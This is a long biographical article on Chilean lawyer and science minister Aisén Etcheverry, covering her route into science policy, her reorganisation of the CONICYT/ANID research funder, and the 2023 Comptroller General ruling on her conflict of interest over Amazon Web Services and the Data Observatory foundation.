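# Aisén Etcheverry: lawyer, first director of Chile's research agency and science minister

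## Who is Aisén Etcheverry, and how did a lawyer come to work in science policy?

Aisén Amalia Etcheverry Escudero is a Chilean lawyer who has led both her country's public research funder and its science ministry. She became executive director of the National Commission for Scientific and Technological Research (CONICYT) in August 2019, and the first director of its successor, the National Research and Development Agency (ANID), on 1 January 2020. According to the OECD's *Aisén Etcheverry Escudero*, she also headed the government division that coordinates work between ministries and led the national council that advises the President on science strategy. President Gabriel Boric appointed her Minister of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation from 10 March 2023, by a decree published in the state gazette (Diario Oficial, *Nombra Ministros y Ministras de Estado en las carteras que indica*,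 2023). From December 2024 she was also acting government spokesperson, CNN Chile reported. Her resignation as minister took effect on 23 July 2025 (Diario Oficial, *Acepta renuncia de Ministra de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, 2025). She then joined the President's team as head of strategic planning, according to CNN Chile's *Aisén Etcheverry*. She belongs to the Broad Front, a left-wing party.

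Etcheverry has no degree in science. She came to research policy through software, patents and industrial policy, and the Chilean state had defined the job that brought her into the field as a management position.

### The institutions

CONICYT began in 1967 as a body that advised the President on science. By 2019 it was mainly a funder, with 13 programmes. The best known was Fondecyt, the country's main fund for individual research projects. Others paid for postgraduate scholarships, research centres, equipment and astronomy. The Servicio Civil, which runs recruitment for senior state posts, described how CONICYT awarded this money in its profile of the job Etcheverry won, *Director/a Ejecutivo Comisión Nacional de Investigación Científica y Tecnológica* (2019). Researchers applied through an open competition, and outside reviewers initially assessed and preselected the applications. An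 advisory council for the programme recommended projects, and CONICYT's president made the awards.

The executive director ran the organisation and carried out the guidelines of CONICYT's governing council, on which the director also had a seat. CONICYT had 294 employees and another 122 people on fee contracts. Its 2019 budget was about 340 billion pesos, roughly half a billion US dollars at the time. CONICYT dealt with the government through the Education Ministry because Chile had no science ministry.

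Congress changed that with Law 21.105, published in the gazette in August 2018 as Diario Oficial's *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2018). Under the law, the new science ministry proposes policy to the President and designs the funding programmes, which are carried out by ANID, the agency that replaced CONICYT. The ministry may set the programmes' aims, who can apply, how applications are judged and what conditions come with the money. ANID writes the rules of each competition within the ministry's definitions, runs it and pays the winners.

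The law also abolished CONICYT's council and gave the agency's director the power to make awards, but only after a committee of experts has proposed them. The separation between the ministry and the agency is incomplete in both directions. The director needs the ministry's permission to give grant holders more time to meet their obligations, and advises the minister on the design of the programmes that ANID will run.

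The same law also separates science policy from economic policy. The science ministry and ANID are responsible for research, advanced training and science-based innovation until a product goes on the market. The Economy Ministry and CORFO, the state economic development agency, are responsible for entrepreneurship and innovation inside companies. The Education Ministry remains responsible for universities. Before 2019, Etcheverry worked almost entirely on the economic side of this division.

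Etcheverry came to science policy through Chile's senior public management system (Alta Dirección Pública), the competitive process for selecting the heads of public services. The system dates from Law 19.882 of 2003, which followed a national agreement on probity, transparency and the modernisation of the state, according to Servicio Civil's *Manual de Inducción* (2019). The process starts with an independent profile of the job, followed by a public call, recruitment, an evaluation and a shortlist. The President then appoints someone from the list or declares the competition void.

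Directors in this system are chosen on merit, but the government can still dismiss them at will. The Consejo de Alta Dirección Pública, the council that oversees the system, reported in *Funcionamiento del Sistema de Alta Dirección Pública 2019* (2020) that directors stayed 3.1 years on average in 2019, up from 2.2 in 2014, but that about as many as before lost their posts whenever a new coalition came to power. A 2016 legal reform that should have discouraged such dismissals had achieved little.

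### From Oracle to CORFO

The best record of Etcheverry's early career is the file the Servicio Civil published on her as winner of the 2019 competition, *Antecedentes candidato nombrado y candidatos nominados*, which gives start and end months for almost every post. She studied law at the University of Chile from March 1997 to December 2002 and qualified as a lawyer in 2004. In May 2005 she began a year at the University of San Francisco School of Law, where she took a master's degree in international transactions and comparative law.

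Her first recorded job was at Oracle, the American database company, where she worked as a senior business analyst and team leader from September 2006 to March 2009. She entered government in September 2009 as a lawyer in the Education Ministry and stayed until April 2010.

In May 2010 she moved to a post that combined law and technology, as head of public policy and international affairs at the National Institute of Industrial Property (INAPI), the office that handles patents and trademarks. According to a later description by the Servicio Civil, the department's task is to study how the industrial property system works and how to improve it, so that the institute's director can make well-founded policy proposals. Patent rules help decide who can profit from an invention and on what terms others may use it, so this work was already close to innovation policy, though far from funding laboratories.

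She left INAPI in June 2011 to become an adviser in the economy minister's office. In April 2014, a month after the centre-left Michelle Bachelet succeeded the centre-right Sebastián Piñera as president, she moved to an advisory job in the undersecretary's office, where she stayed until December 2015. She returned to the ministry in 2018, under Piñera's second government. Opposing coalitions probably kept hiring her because she had made a name as a specialist, although the file contains nothing on how she got any of these jobs.

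Her work at the ministry is harder to establish. According to AS/COA's *Aisén Etcheverry*, a speaker biography from a policy forum for the Americas, she advised on international negotiations over intellectual property and over technologies connected with personal data. The biography also describes her as a "driving force" behind initiatives on data protection and open access to knowledge. An OECD speaker page describes the negotiations in much the same words, so both probably draw on one official text. The shared wording includes no treaty names or dates. The subject matter fits her training well enough, and there is no reason to doubt that she did this work, but the claim that she was a "driving force" needs better evidence than a speaker biography.

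Etcheverry then moved to CORFO, where in January 2016 she took charge of Health + Development, one of its "strategic programmes". These programmes brought companies, universities and public bodies in a sector together to agree on a roadmap and then find money for its projects. According to CORFO's *Informe Gestión Programas Transforma 2014-2017*, the roadmaps of all the programmes together contained more than 1,200 projects, with nearly 496 million US dollars committed between 2015 and 2017. The nine fields in which programmes were running in February 2018 did not include health, but they did include digital transformation, to which Etcheverry had moved.

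From January to November 2017 she was executive director of a new CORFO committee for digital technology. CORFO set it up in December 2016 as the Smart Industries Committee, but the selection file calls it the Digital Transformation Committee. The Finance Ministry resolution *Designa representante del Subsecretario de Hacienda, en el Consejo Directivo* (Diario Oficial, 2019) shows that these are the same body, since it uses both names and links them to the same founding resolution.

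Six years later, Etcheverry (2023) wrote in *Complementa Informe, acompaña antecedentes y solicita audiencia* that she had been responsible for designing the committee and getting it started. That meant drawing up a budget, hiring the team, designing the committee's governance, making it known across the country and writing a strategy for projects in health, construction and mining. Eduardo Bitrán, then head of CORFO, supervised the work, and a board made the committee's decisions.

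She wrote this letter in her own defence to the Comptroller General, who reviews the legality of the administration's actions. It helped her case to show that the committee had taken up her time at CORFO and that she was not involved in another project there. She also says her time there began in January 2017, leaving out the year in the health programme that appears in the selection file. However, her account of the committee agrees with the other records.

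Bitrán presented the committee to the public in early September 2017, before an audience of more than a thousand. He described some of its projects in an interview that month (Isla, 2017, *Entrevista al vicepresidente ejecutivo de Corfo, Eduardo Bitran*). In health, there was an electronic prescription that different systems could read, and a medical record that would follow patients between clinics was due to start by the end of the year. In construction, the Public Works Ministry had begun using building information modelling, in which a building is planned and managed through a shared digital model, on projects worth 70 per cent of its budget for the year. A scholarship scheme for a thousand programmers was to grow to three thousand places.

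Bitrán spoke of more than three years of preparation, so much of this must have begun before Etcheverry arrived, and he did not mention her in the interview. She left two months after the launch. Her role is therefore best described as she put it in her letter, as building the organisation. It is unclear how far she was responsible for the projects themselves.

After CORFO, she worked from January to June 2018 as public policy manager for the Southern Cone at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company. That job later led to the conflict-of-interest case described in Agência Pública's *The revolving door minister* (2025). In August 2018 she was back at the Economy Ministry as an adviser in its Economy of the Future unit, where some of her work involved the Data Observatory, a planned foundation for large scientific datasets. She was still there when the CONICYT post came up.

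### The competition of 2019

The vacancy arose when Christian Nicolai Orellana resigned as executive director. The senior management council approved the profile for a successor on 12 March 2019. The only legal requirements were any professional degree of at least eight semesters and five years of professional experience, so candidates did not need a doctorate or a record in research.

The weighting of the criteria supports this. Experience and knowledge counted for 20 per cent, and so did the ability to manage and get results. Internal leadership and external relations counted for 15 per cent each, and strategic vision, crisis management, and innovation and flexibility for 10 per cent each. Scientific research appeared only under experience, as one of several backgrounds the selectors would value, alongside public policy, public funding schemes and the redesign of organisations. Experience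 in education or innovation would also count.

That makes sense given the job. The profile called for shorter procedures, digital services to replace a collection of unconnected databases, and someone to take CONICYT through its conversion into ANID without interrupting grants and scholarships. These are management problems, so a candidate who had just set up a digital committee inside a state agency had relevant experience, regardless of how much she knew about research.

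Her record was thinner on managerial experience. The profile specified at least three years in managerial positions, and her posts at INAPI, CORFO and AWS total a little over three. None lasted much longer than a year, though she had also led a team at Oracle.

The Servicio Civil opened the competition on 25 March and extended the call in April. Ten candidates reached the interviews: two lawyers, five civil engineers of various kinds, a business graduate, an anthropologist and a marine biologist. The file lists a doctorate for only one of them, an engineer whose doctorate was in the social sciences of work. The competition had drawn managers and administrators, in line with the job profile, so a lawyer was not very unusual among them.

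Etcheverry came first on a shortlist of four, with a mark of 6.1 on the Chilean scale of 1 to 7. Two other candidates scored 6.0 and one scored 5.9. The selectors credited her with a strategic outlook, good management skills and the ability to mobilise others behind a goal. They cited digital transformation in health, construction and mining as evidence that she could lead complex technology projects. Those are the three fields of the CORFO committee, so her ten months of work there seem to have helped her candidacy a good deal.

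A lead of a tenth of a point is too small to settle much, and the President made the final decision. Piñera received the shortlist on 9 July and chose Etcheverry on 26 July. The only reason given in the appointment decree, Diario Oficial's *Nombra a doña Aisén Amalia Etcheverry Escudero, Directora Ejecutiva* (2019), is that she met the legal requirements and fitted the profile, which was presumably true of the other three as well. She was already working for his government at the Economy Ministry, which may have helped her, but nothing in the decree or the selection file shows that it did. No applicant filed a complaint about the process.

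She took office on 6 August 2019 for a renewable three-year term. The Education Minister, Marcela Cubillos, signed the decree alongside Piñera. The science ministry existed in law but was not yet operating. Its administrative arm, the Subsecretaría de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación, started work on 1 October.

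## What did she change as head of CONICYT and ANID?

Etcheverry ran CONICYT for its last five months and then ANID until 30 March 2022. She reorganised the funder, changed how several competitions judged applicants and opened emergency funds for research on COVID-19 and drought. Over the same period, the number of new scholarships fell sharply after budget cuts from outside the agency. Most of the evidence comes from ANID's own reports, including one on the performance goals she personally had to meet, so the favourable figures call for some caution.

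### From 14 programmes to five divisions

Law 21.105 had already settled the largest questions, including the ministry's control of policy. Besides CONICYT's programmes, ANID took over the Millennium Science Initiative, which funds research centres, and a technology unit from CORFO. In ANID's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, Andrés Couve, the first science minister, listed the restructuring of CONICYT among his own team's main tasks, but Etcheverry and her staff designed the agency's internal structure.

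They based a first plan on about a month of analysis. According to ANID's *Resultados de la Gestión año 2020*, they concluded that CONICYT's structure slowed decisions. Fondecyt took more than a third of the budget but had the same rank and administrative weight as a programme that took under 2 per cent. There were too many councils, and some departments duplicated one another's work. Of more than 185 job descriptions, almost three quarters applied to only one person each.

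The team first grouped the programmes into six provisional areas. Outside specialists then mapped the procedures, and the team checked the areas against that map. A resolution of 17 January 2020 turned the areas into divisions. Two more resolutions in December 2020 set the organisation chart and each division's duties, and another in December 2021 did the same for the departments below them.

The reports count 14 old programmes, one more than the job profile of 2019. They now belonged to five operating divisions:

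- scholarships
- individual research projects, which meant Fondecyt
- research centres and group projects
- applied research
- networks, including international cooperation, regional work and access to scientific information

A sixth division handled staff, finance and technology. The number of second-tier heads fell from 21 to 6, and the number of committees and councils from 20 to 5, one for each operating division. Much of the cut in committees was due to the law, which made ANID the successor to Fondecyt's two governing councils. The number of third-tier heads fell only from 25 to 24, so the reform mainly reduced senior management.

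Etcheverry explained the purpose to the University of Chile's senate, an elected body that helps govern the university, on 4 March 2021. She said the agency wanted to show how its funds differed, how they connected and where demand was growing, so that it could make a better case for more money (minutes in Universidad de Chile, *Plenaria N° 618*, 2021).

There is some evidence that the new structure also saved time. According to ANID's *Informe Objetivo 5*, the report on her performance goals, drafting the rules of a competition took one month, down from three. Divisions now met with legal, finance and technology staff when drafting began. The report does not break down the figures by competition, so the saving is hard to check.

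Progress on the computer systems was slower. CONICYT had about 32 platforms, mostly built for particular competitions, and staff had to move data between them by hand. By the end of 2021 ANID had only begun to integrate them. The pandemic sped up some simpler changes. Grant holders signed more than 7,200 agreements electronically and could submit their expense accounts online instead of on paper, which had filled a warehouse every year. Etcheverry told the senate that her staff wanted to keep digital submission but that the Comptroller General was refusing permission.

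Lack of money was part of the problem. According to ANID's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2021*, operating costs took about 3.6 per cent of the budget on average. The 2021 budget was 395.6 billion pesos, so that share comes to 14.2 billion pesos, or about 19 million US dollars. ANID managed 13,406 projects and scholarships that year, so it had a little over a million pesos, or about 1,400 dollars, to run each one, including selecting new winners and checking accounts. In her talk, Etcheverry gave the share as 3.8 per cent and pointed out that a Fondecyt project gets 20 per cent for overheads.

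ANID had 403 staff in 2021, slightly fewer than CONICYT's 416 in 2019. The main change was that the number of people on fee contracts, which give less security than a public post, fell from 122 to 37, though an annex to the 2021 report gives the later figure as 50. In 2020, ANID moved 65 people from fee contracts to regular ones.

### Emergency funds and national priorities

In 2020 ANID ran a competition for research on COVID-19 and chose the winners within two months of opening it. Projects had to be feasible within a year, and they could come from the social sciences and humanities as well as medicine. Winners had to make their results free for anyone to use. ANID received 1,054 proposals and funded 65 of them, about 6 per cent, including two from the waiting list. A fund for drought research followed in 2021.

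ANID justified the funds by saying that Chile already had the scientific capacity and that the right incentives would direct it towards urgent problems. The response to the COVID-19 call supports this, since researchers were clearly willing and money was the limit. Whose idea the funds were is less clear. The ministry designs funding programmes under the law, and MinCiencia's *Reporte Primer Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación 2019–2022* lists both funds among the ministry's achievements. The agency carried out the quick selection.

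ANID also reports that money directed to national priorities rose by 50 per cent from its 2019 level. The agency achieved this increase partly by reserving calls in existing competitions for subjects such as climate change, satellites and the health crisis. In the same report, ANID gives directed money for 2022 as 14 billion pesos, for 83 new projects. If the two figures describe the same money, it rose from about 9 billion to 14 billion, still less than 4 per cent of the agency's budget. Etcheverry told the senators that Chile needed both targeted and curiosity-driven research, and that the agency was trying to balance them.

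### Equity in the competitions

In September 2020, ANID and the universities' vice-rectors for research set up working groups on inequality in science. The 62 participants looked at differences between women and men, between regions and between disciplines, and at insecure jobs. They proposed 23 measures.

Etcheverry gave the senate the figures behind the work on gender. Women received almost half of doctoral scholarships but led only a little over 30 per cent of the research projects funded each year. Outside the Millennium centres, roughly 20 to 30 per cent of research centre directors were women. When a senator asked about the causes, Etcheverry said she was not an expert on gender and referred the senate to the ministry's undersecretariat, which was preparing a national policy.

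The agency's best-known measure was blind evaluation. In the 2020 round of Fondecyt Iniciación, the competition for early-career researchers, reviewers did the technical assessment of each proposal without knowing who wrote it. This was meant to stop an applicant's identity from influencing the mark, and it gave less weight to publication records. ANID's *Anexo Guia Iniciacion 2023* states that the 2023 round also used blind evaluation. ANID's annual report refers to blind evaluation "in Fondecyt", but the more detailed report on her goals mentions only this competition.

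Other changes let a researcher who had given birth or adopted a child ask reviewers to consider her publications over a longer period, because time spent on care reduces output. More than 20 competitions allowed winners extra time to finish a project after parental leave, usually up to six months and without extra money. When two applications had equal marks, the place went to the applicant whose sex had fewer winners. ANID lists the rule changes but has no results on who won afterwards, so it is unclear how much difference they made.

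ANID introduced bonuses for remote areas and incentives for researchers to move within the country. It also tested a preference for regional applicants in equipment grants and funded five projects, one in each of the country's large zones, to identify what local science lacked and draw up a plan. The agency had no regional offices and relied on the ministry's regional secretariats and regional governments.

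By June 2021 ANID had carried out 71 per cent of the measures on gender and half of those on regions, but only 25 per cent of those on insecure work and 22 per cent of those on disciplines. Overall, that is about 40 per cent of the measures. The agency's report for the whole year gives a figure above 70 per cent, which would mean very fast progress in six months.

Insecure work was probably the hardest of these problems for a funder to solve, because universities set their own employment terms. Etcheverry said that more than 25,000 people, about 40 per cent of them support staff, had received some pay from Fondecyt projects in three years. They received an average of 560,000 pesos each, according to the agency's incomplete records, but she did not know how many worked full time. She hoped to address the problem with the universities during 2021.

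### Open access

ANID argued for open access on the grounds that knowledge produced with public money should benefit the public and therefore be available for use. It drafted a policy covering both publications and research data, held a public consultation and released the results in November 2020. A special fund helped universities build capacity for open science. The agency also planned a network of university libraries to replace its expensive journal subscriptions, which reached only some researchers and students. In 2021 it signed an agreement with the Data Observatory, the foundation Etcheverry had helped plan at the Economy Ministry.

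This work was unfinished when she left. ANID expected to publish the final policy in 2022, because it first had to settle the legal framework, the differences between disciplines and its relations with publishers. The agency opened its own data sooner, releasing the figures behind its statistical report for 2020 in reusable formats so that others could analyse and correct them.

### What happened to the money

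The table compares CONICYT's final year with ANID's first two years. The success rates come from ANID's *Compendio estadístico 2023* (2023), and the other figures come from the annual reports.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (billion pesos) | 358.0 | 354.5 | 395.6 |
| Share of budget spent | 95.2% | 96% | 99% |
| Competitions closed | 58 | 35 | 51 |
| New scholarships and related awards | 2,249 | 1,359 | 1,299 |
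| New Fondecyt projects | 1,165 | 1,105 | 871 |
| Admissible applications funded | 32.7% | 27.5% | 32.7% |

ANID kept spending its budget through the pandemic and the transition from CONICYT, which was an administrative achievement. Its 2021 budget was larger partly because it included programmes transferred from CORFO, and spending is a poor measure of how many people the agency helped. ANID attributes the drop in competitions in 2020 to timing, since nine more were due to finish early in 2021. The share of applications funded also fell in 2020, probably in part because the COVID-19 call had a very low success rate.

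The fall in scholarships has a clearer cause. Becas Chile, the state programme for postgraduate study abroad, has run since 2008, according to Dipres' *Informe de Detalle de Programas Sociales*. In 2020 the authorities suspended new calls for applications to the programme, and for short stays abroad, research networks and language courses. La Región Hoy (2020) reported that they wanted to redirect money during the emergency and considered such travel unworkable that year. CONICYT had made 902 awards for study abroad in 2019, so the suspension could explain almost all of the drop of 890 in 2020.

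ANID's reports attribute the suspensions to budget restrictions from the Finance Ministry. By Etcheverry's account to the senate, the science ministry and ANID chose where the cuts would fall. For the 2021 budget, the government made every public body justify its spending from zero, and the science sector knew that cuts would follow. The science authorities' main decision was to protect research capacity inside Chile, because rebuilding it later would be costly. They therefore moved money from Becas Chile to Fondecyt, research centres and scholarships at Chilean universities.

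That was a reasonable choice. A research group that loses its funding may break up for good, while a scholarship competition can reopen a year later, although that did not help graduates who had planned to leave in 2021. She said the transfer would keep the number of Fondecyt projects at an equivalent level, but ANID counted a quarter fewer new projects for 2021 than for 2019. Some of the drop may be due to when the agency announced the winners. Later, as minister, she said in an interview in La Tercera's *becas en Chile* that Chile needed study abroad less than it had 10 or 15 years earlier.

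### The critics and her replies

The senators mostly agreed with her about what was wrong but doubted that anything would be done. Luis Hinojosa objected that the extra money for domestic science had come out of Becas Chile, and that overall funding had not grown for years. Sergio Lavandero put that funding at 0.34 per cent of GDP and said that successive governments had diagnosed the problems well but failed to act.

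Etcheverry replied that scientists were using the wrong argument. The budget office judges programmes by their effects, she said, so a request based on a percentage of GDP leads to questions about where former scholarship holders work and how many good projects go unfunded. The sector had measured these things poorly, and she accepted part of the blame on the administration's behalf. Her answer was practical and fit her reorganisation, but she offered no evidence that better data would have changed the budget office's decisions.

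Hinojosa also questioned the agency's idea of excellence. Couve had reportedly told biologists that funding more projects would lower the quality of the projects. Etcheverry did not defend that claim. She said the cut-off depended on both marks and available money, and that a significant number of proposals that reviewers considered worth funding got nothing.

One way to fund them was with private money, which the law allowed ANID to accept. In 2020 the agency arranged a three-million-dollar donation from the mining company Anglo American, which would have no role in choosing projects. The plan failed after people objected to a polluting industry paying for public research, some of it on climate change. Etcheverry thought the objections were fair, but noted that the Comptroller General had confirmed the agency's power to take such money. She hoped to try again with other donors.

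ANID had also used the category "approved without funding" for Fondecyt proposals. In June 2021 Etcheverry and Alejandra Vidales, the head of the Fondecyt division, withdrew it because of the risk of negative effects, and promised to look for other ways to show the need for more public funding (Vidales and Etcheverry, 2021).

María Soledad Berríos praised the agency for becoming friendlier and less bureaucratic than CONICYT, which she remembered as distrustful of researchers. She worried about ANID's independence, since it now answered to a political ministry. She also criticised the secrecy around a CORFO competition for a clean technology institute, in which a US consortium had won millions of dollars. Etcheverry answered that CORFO had used outside evaluators for that competition, while ANID organised its own evaluations with scientists from each field. She did not say what would protect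 the agency from a future minister.

Liliana Galdámez said that in her field, members of the Fondecyt study groups, the panels of researchers that help judge applications, kept winning grants themselves. Etcheverry replied that any member who applied had to withdraw from judging at every stage of that competition, and she asked for details so she could check the case. She also pointed to ANID's published evaluation guide, *Guía de evaluación de proyectos de investigación* (2020), and to plans for a public log of the process.

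That month the Fondecyt division proposed a pilot for choosing panel members from a database of everyone who had won a Fondecyt Regular or Iniciación grant in the previous seven years, balancing the panels by discipline, sex and region. Selection would depend less on personal contacts, but past winners would still judge new applicants.

Scholarship holders had a more urgent complaint about delays caused by the pandemic. In a July 2021 survey of 549 master's and doctoral students by ANIP, an association of postgraduate researchers, more than half reported delays of between six months and over a year. *Comunicado becarios y becarias pandemia* (2021) used the survey to call for urgent help. According to the statement, the ministry and ANID had refused to extend scholarships for study in Chile on the grounds that students already had a competitive route. Students with serious delays were perhaps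 more likely to answer the survey, but even a much lower share would have meant hundreds of students, since ANID was supporting more than 4,000 doctoral students alone.

Etcheverry could not have changed the scholarship rules alone, because government decrees set them. In August 2020 ANID sent the ministry a proposal for new rules, with fewer separate benefits to administer and more ways for graduates to repay the state, such as building international research networks. The agency still listed reforming the rules among its tasks for 2022.

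## Did her work for Amazon create a conflict of interest?

The Comptroller General ruled in August 2023 that it did. Etcheverry left AWS in June 2018, and nine months later, as an adviser at the Economy Ministry, she helped examine an AWS proposal to become a founder of the Data Observatory. The Comptroller General found that she should not have taken part. Etcheverry, who was science minister by the time of the ruling, faced no penalty and denies that there was a conflict.

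### From AWS to the Economy Ministry

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hired Etcheverry on 15 January 2018 as a public policy manager for Latin America. The company's *Contrato de trabajo* (2018) required her to represent AWS before senior officials, particularly in the Southern Cone, and to arrange meetings between them and AWS executives. Much of the contract was evidently pasted from a job advertisement. AWS wanted a "well-connected individual" with at least five years' experience in lobbying or comparable work in a legislature or government.

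Etcheverry's job at AWS was, in ordinary terms, lobbying. In a July 2023 letter to the Comptroller General, she wrote that she had promoted rules to make cloud services easier to use in Chile, above all in the public sector. The work was connected with AWS's plan to build a data centre there. She dealt with the banking regulator, and with the state purchasing agency over its framework agreements for cloud services.

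The gap before she returned to government was shorter than her selection file suggests. The file gives August 2018 as her start date at the Economy Ministry, but *Certificado* (Riveros, 2023), a statement from the ministry's personnel unit, dates her contract from 18 July 2018 to 14 July 2019. Her duties covered the digital economy, science and projects of the Strategic Investment Fund linked to the technology industry. That fund had paid for the early work on the Data Observatory. Etcheverry left the fund out when she described the job in her letter, although she attached the certificate. She may simply have been quoting her contract. She later told journalists that she had been on a team of six that took the steps leading to the foundation's creation.

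### How AWS became a founder

The project began before she joined AWS. Chile has more astronomical observatories than any other country, and they produce enormous datasets. In late 2016, CORFO began studying what the economy could gain from this data. It surveyed specialists around the world, and the roughly 400 replies pointed to data science, more than astronomy, as the main opportunity. The consultancy EY then found that astronomers were five to ten years ahead of other industries in analysing big data, and that farming and mining could use their methods. In 2018 the new government moved the project to the Economy Ministry. Etcheverry says she had no part in designing it while she was at CORFO.

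In August and September 2018, newspapers in Chile and the United States reported that officials and AWS had discussed whether the company might host the astronomical data. Chile was competing with Argentina for AWS's regional data centre, and according to the reports Agência Pública cites, an agreement on the data would help Chile's chances. The project Etcheverry now advised on was therefore tied to the investment she had worked on at AWS.

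The ministry published a call for founders on 7 January 2019. It extended the deadline from 15 February to 15 March to attract more proposals, but received only three, from AWS, Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and the consultancy Deloitte. Seven people at the ministry examined the proposals. Four, including Etcheverry and the project's head, Demián Arancibia, came from the Economy of the Future unit. The others came from the legal division, the communications staff and the astronomy data project.

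The rules of the call gave 40 per cent of the mark to cash, 40 per cent to contributions in kind ("capacities") and 20 per cent to strategic fit, but only if more than three proposals arrived. Exactly three did, so the team gave no marks and only checked whether each proposal met the minimum requirements, especially the minimum contribution. The team met the applicants' technical staff on 26 and 27 March and 1 April to clarify some points. Deloitte's proposal failed the check, and on 16 April the government announced AWS and the university as founders.

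The university offered 2.6 million US dollars in cash and about the same in capacities. AWS offered one dollar in cash and 12.7 million dollars in credits for its own computing services. If the team had scored the proposals, AWS would presumably have done very badly on cash. Because the team didn't score them, AWS only had to reach the minimum, which Arancibia put at close to five million dollars in cash and capacities combined.

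AWS did not expect much profit from the foundation. Felipe Ramírez, later its manager in Chile, told the journalists that the company wanted to show banks and retailers that it could handle such volumes of data. AWS also gained a board seat for Teresa Carlson, its global head of public-sector business, alongside the university and two ministers, according to The Standard CIO's *AWS y Gobierno de Chile lanzan el proyecto Observatorio de Datos* (2019).

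On 10 March 2019, five days before the call's deadline, Etcheverry told the newspaper El Mercurio about three trial projects involving AWS and the university, which were meant to "show that the idea works". The trials do not appear in the official project documents that the Chilean outlet LaBot obtained. They may have been a sensible test of the technology, but they probably also gave a head start to two of the applicants, whose proposals Etcheverry was about to examine.

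In May the Council of Rectors, which represented Chile's traditional universities, complained that the government had steered the process to keep out institutions that should have taken part.

### The Comptroller General's rulings

The Comptroller General has ruled on the Data Observatory at least three times. The 2020 and 2022 rulings concerned the foundation itself, and the 2023 ruling concerned Etcheverry. On 3 September 2020 the office objected to the decree that created the foundation. It said that the ministry had not shown that it held a public competition under formally approved rules, and that there was no guarantee the foundation would use the data properly or not sell it.

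In response, the government corrected the statutes, retroactively validated the 2019 selection and promised a new call for further contributors. The Comptroller General approved the revised decree in May 2021. The only applicant that July was the Chilean Virtual Observatory, an astronomy data project at Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María. Six evaluators from the two ministries rejected it because of the capacities it offered and its poor fit with the foundation's strategy. Etcheverry was running ANID by then and took no part. AWS and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez remained the only private contributors. In April 2022 the Comptroller General confirmed that the law allowed the President to have ministers set up such a foundation, as long as it exercised no public powers. Etcheverry quotes that ruling in her letter.

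In August 2023, after a complaint, the Comptroller General found that Etcheverry had a duty to abstain from the team that examined the proposals, because only months earlier she had held a managerial post at one of the applicants. The office did not open a sanctions process because she no longer worked at the Economy Ministry, a rather formal reason given that she was a serving minister.

CNN Chile summarised the ruling on 9 August, but its summary could mislead readers on two points. It can be read as saying that Etcheverry was still an AWS employee in 2019, although she had left in 2018. It also quotes a remark about the small financial contribution AWS "habría ofrecido" ("is said to have offered"). Spanish officials often use this conditional form for claims they have not established, so the remark may well come from the complaint.

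Article 62 of Law 18.575, the basic law on the state administration, requires officials to abstain from decisions when any circumstance reduces their impartiality. In a 2014 ruling, the Comptroller General held that this duty covers examining or studying a matter as well as deciding it, and that a potential effect on impartiality is enough to trigger it. The office also applies the rules on probity to people hired on fee contracts, as Etcheverry was.

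Under a separate rule, according to Agência Pública, officials have a conflict of interest if they make a decision affecting a company where they worked in the previous two years. The rule, article 12 of Law 19.880 on administrative procedure, is broader than that. It applies to anyone who has provided professional services to an interested party within two years, and it requires them to stay out of the whole procedure. Etcheverry was well within the two-year period.

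### Her defence

Etcheverry wrote in her letter that AWS and the university both met the requirements, so the team did not have to choose between them. Agência Pública wrongly reports her main argument as that AWS was the only applicant to meet them.

She wrote that she had no role in AWS's bid. This is plausible, since the ministry opened the call more than six months after she left the company, and nobody has produced evidence against it. But her denial does not answer the complaint, because the two-year rule covers any work for the applicant. Someone who spent five months promoting AWS's interests to the Chilean state could reasonably seem partial to AWS, even if she had never heard of the Data Observatory while she worked there.

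Her main argument was that the team took no decision. She said it only confirmed which proposals were admissible and the minister made the award, so there was no administrative act from which she could have abstained. The minister did make the award, but the team's check eliminated Deloitte. She also contradicted herself, writing in one passage that the team's "examination" was limited to admissibility and in another that there was no examination at all.

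The argument fails anyway if the duty covers examining and studying a matter, and Etcheverry had reason to know that it did. Two months earlier, she had signed the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Declara inhabilidad por los motivos que indica* (2023), a resolution on her own position at the foundation. She attached the resolution, which quotes the 2014 ruling on this point, to her letter.

She also wrote that she had no personal or financial interest in the foundation, and cited two of her public declarations of interests and assets. The journalists who later obtained the Comptroller General's file reported nothing contradicting this. Her response answers a suspicion of corruption well, but the duty to abstain can apply even without a financial interest.

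The Comptroller General was therefore right on the law, judging by the published evidence. That does not show that Etcheverry favoured AWS, because an official can breach the duty to abstain without helping anyone. The rule exists to prevent doubt about decisions as well as bad decisions. She was one of seven people on the team, and AWS's offer was well above the minimum if the credits counted at face value. Even if the team had admitted Deloitte, three proposals would still have been too few for scoring, so AWS would probably have kept its place.

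Showing favouritism would take evidence that the team waived a requirement for AWS or that Etcheverry shaped the call to suit the company. The one-dollar cash offer and the trial projects are reasons to ask whether either happened, but they do not prove it.

### The foundation's board and the meetings with AWS

Etcheverry was entitled to a seat on the foundation's board as science minister, but the resolution of 17 May 2023 removed her from it for a reason unrelated to AWS. In November 2021, as head of ANID, she had signed the agreement under which the agency paid the state's contribution to the foundation and supervised how the foundation spent it. Ministerio de Ciencia gives the amount as 3.2 million pesos, or about 4,000 dollars, which is so little that the figure is probably in thousands of pesos. Her undersecretary could not take the seat either, having publicly criticised the foundation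 in 2020, so it went to the environment minister.

Etcheverry withdrew under article 12 of Law 19.880, which also contains the two-year rule. In her letter, she wrote that she had done so within a few days of becoming minister. It was nearly ten weeks, and the Comptroller General had already begun asking questions, since the ministry sent its first reply on 25 April. She was still right to withdraw, but her withdrawal is weaker evidence of caution than she suggested.

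In September 2023, a month after the ruling, she met two Amazon executives in New York to discuss technological development and artificial intelligence in Chile. They were Reuben Smith-Vaughan, the company's public policy director for Latin America, who had worked there at the same time as Etcheverry in 2018, and Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who directed global AI policy at AWS. She also met representatives of Google and Meta on the trip.

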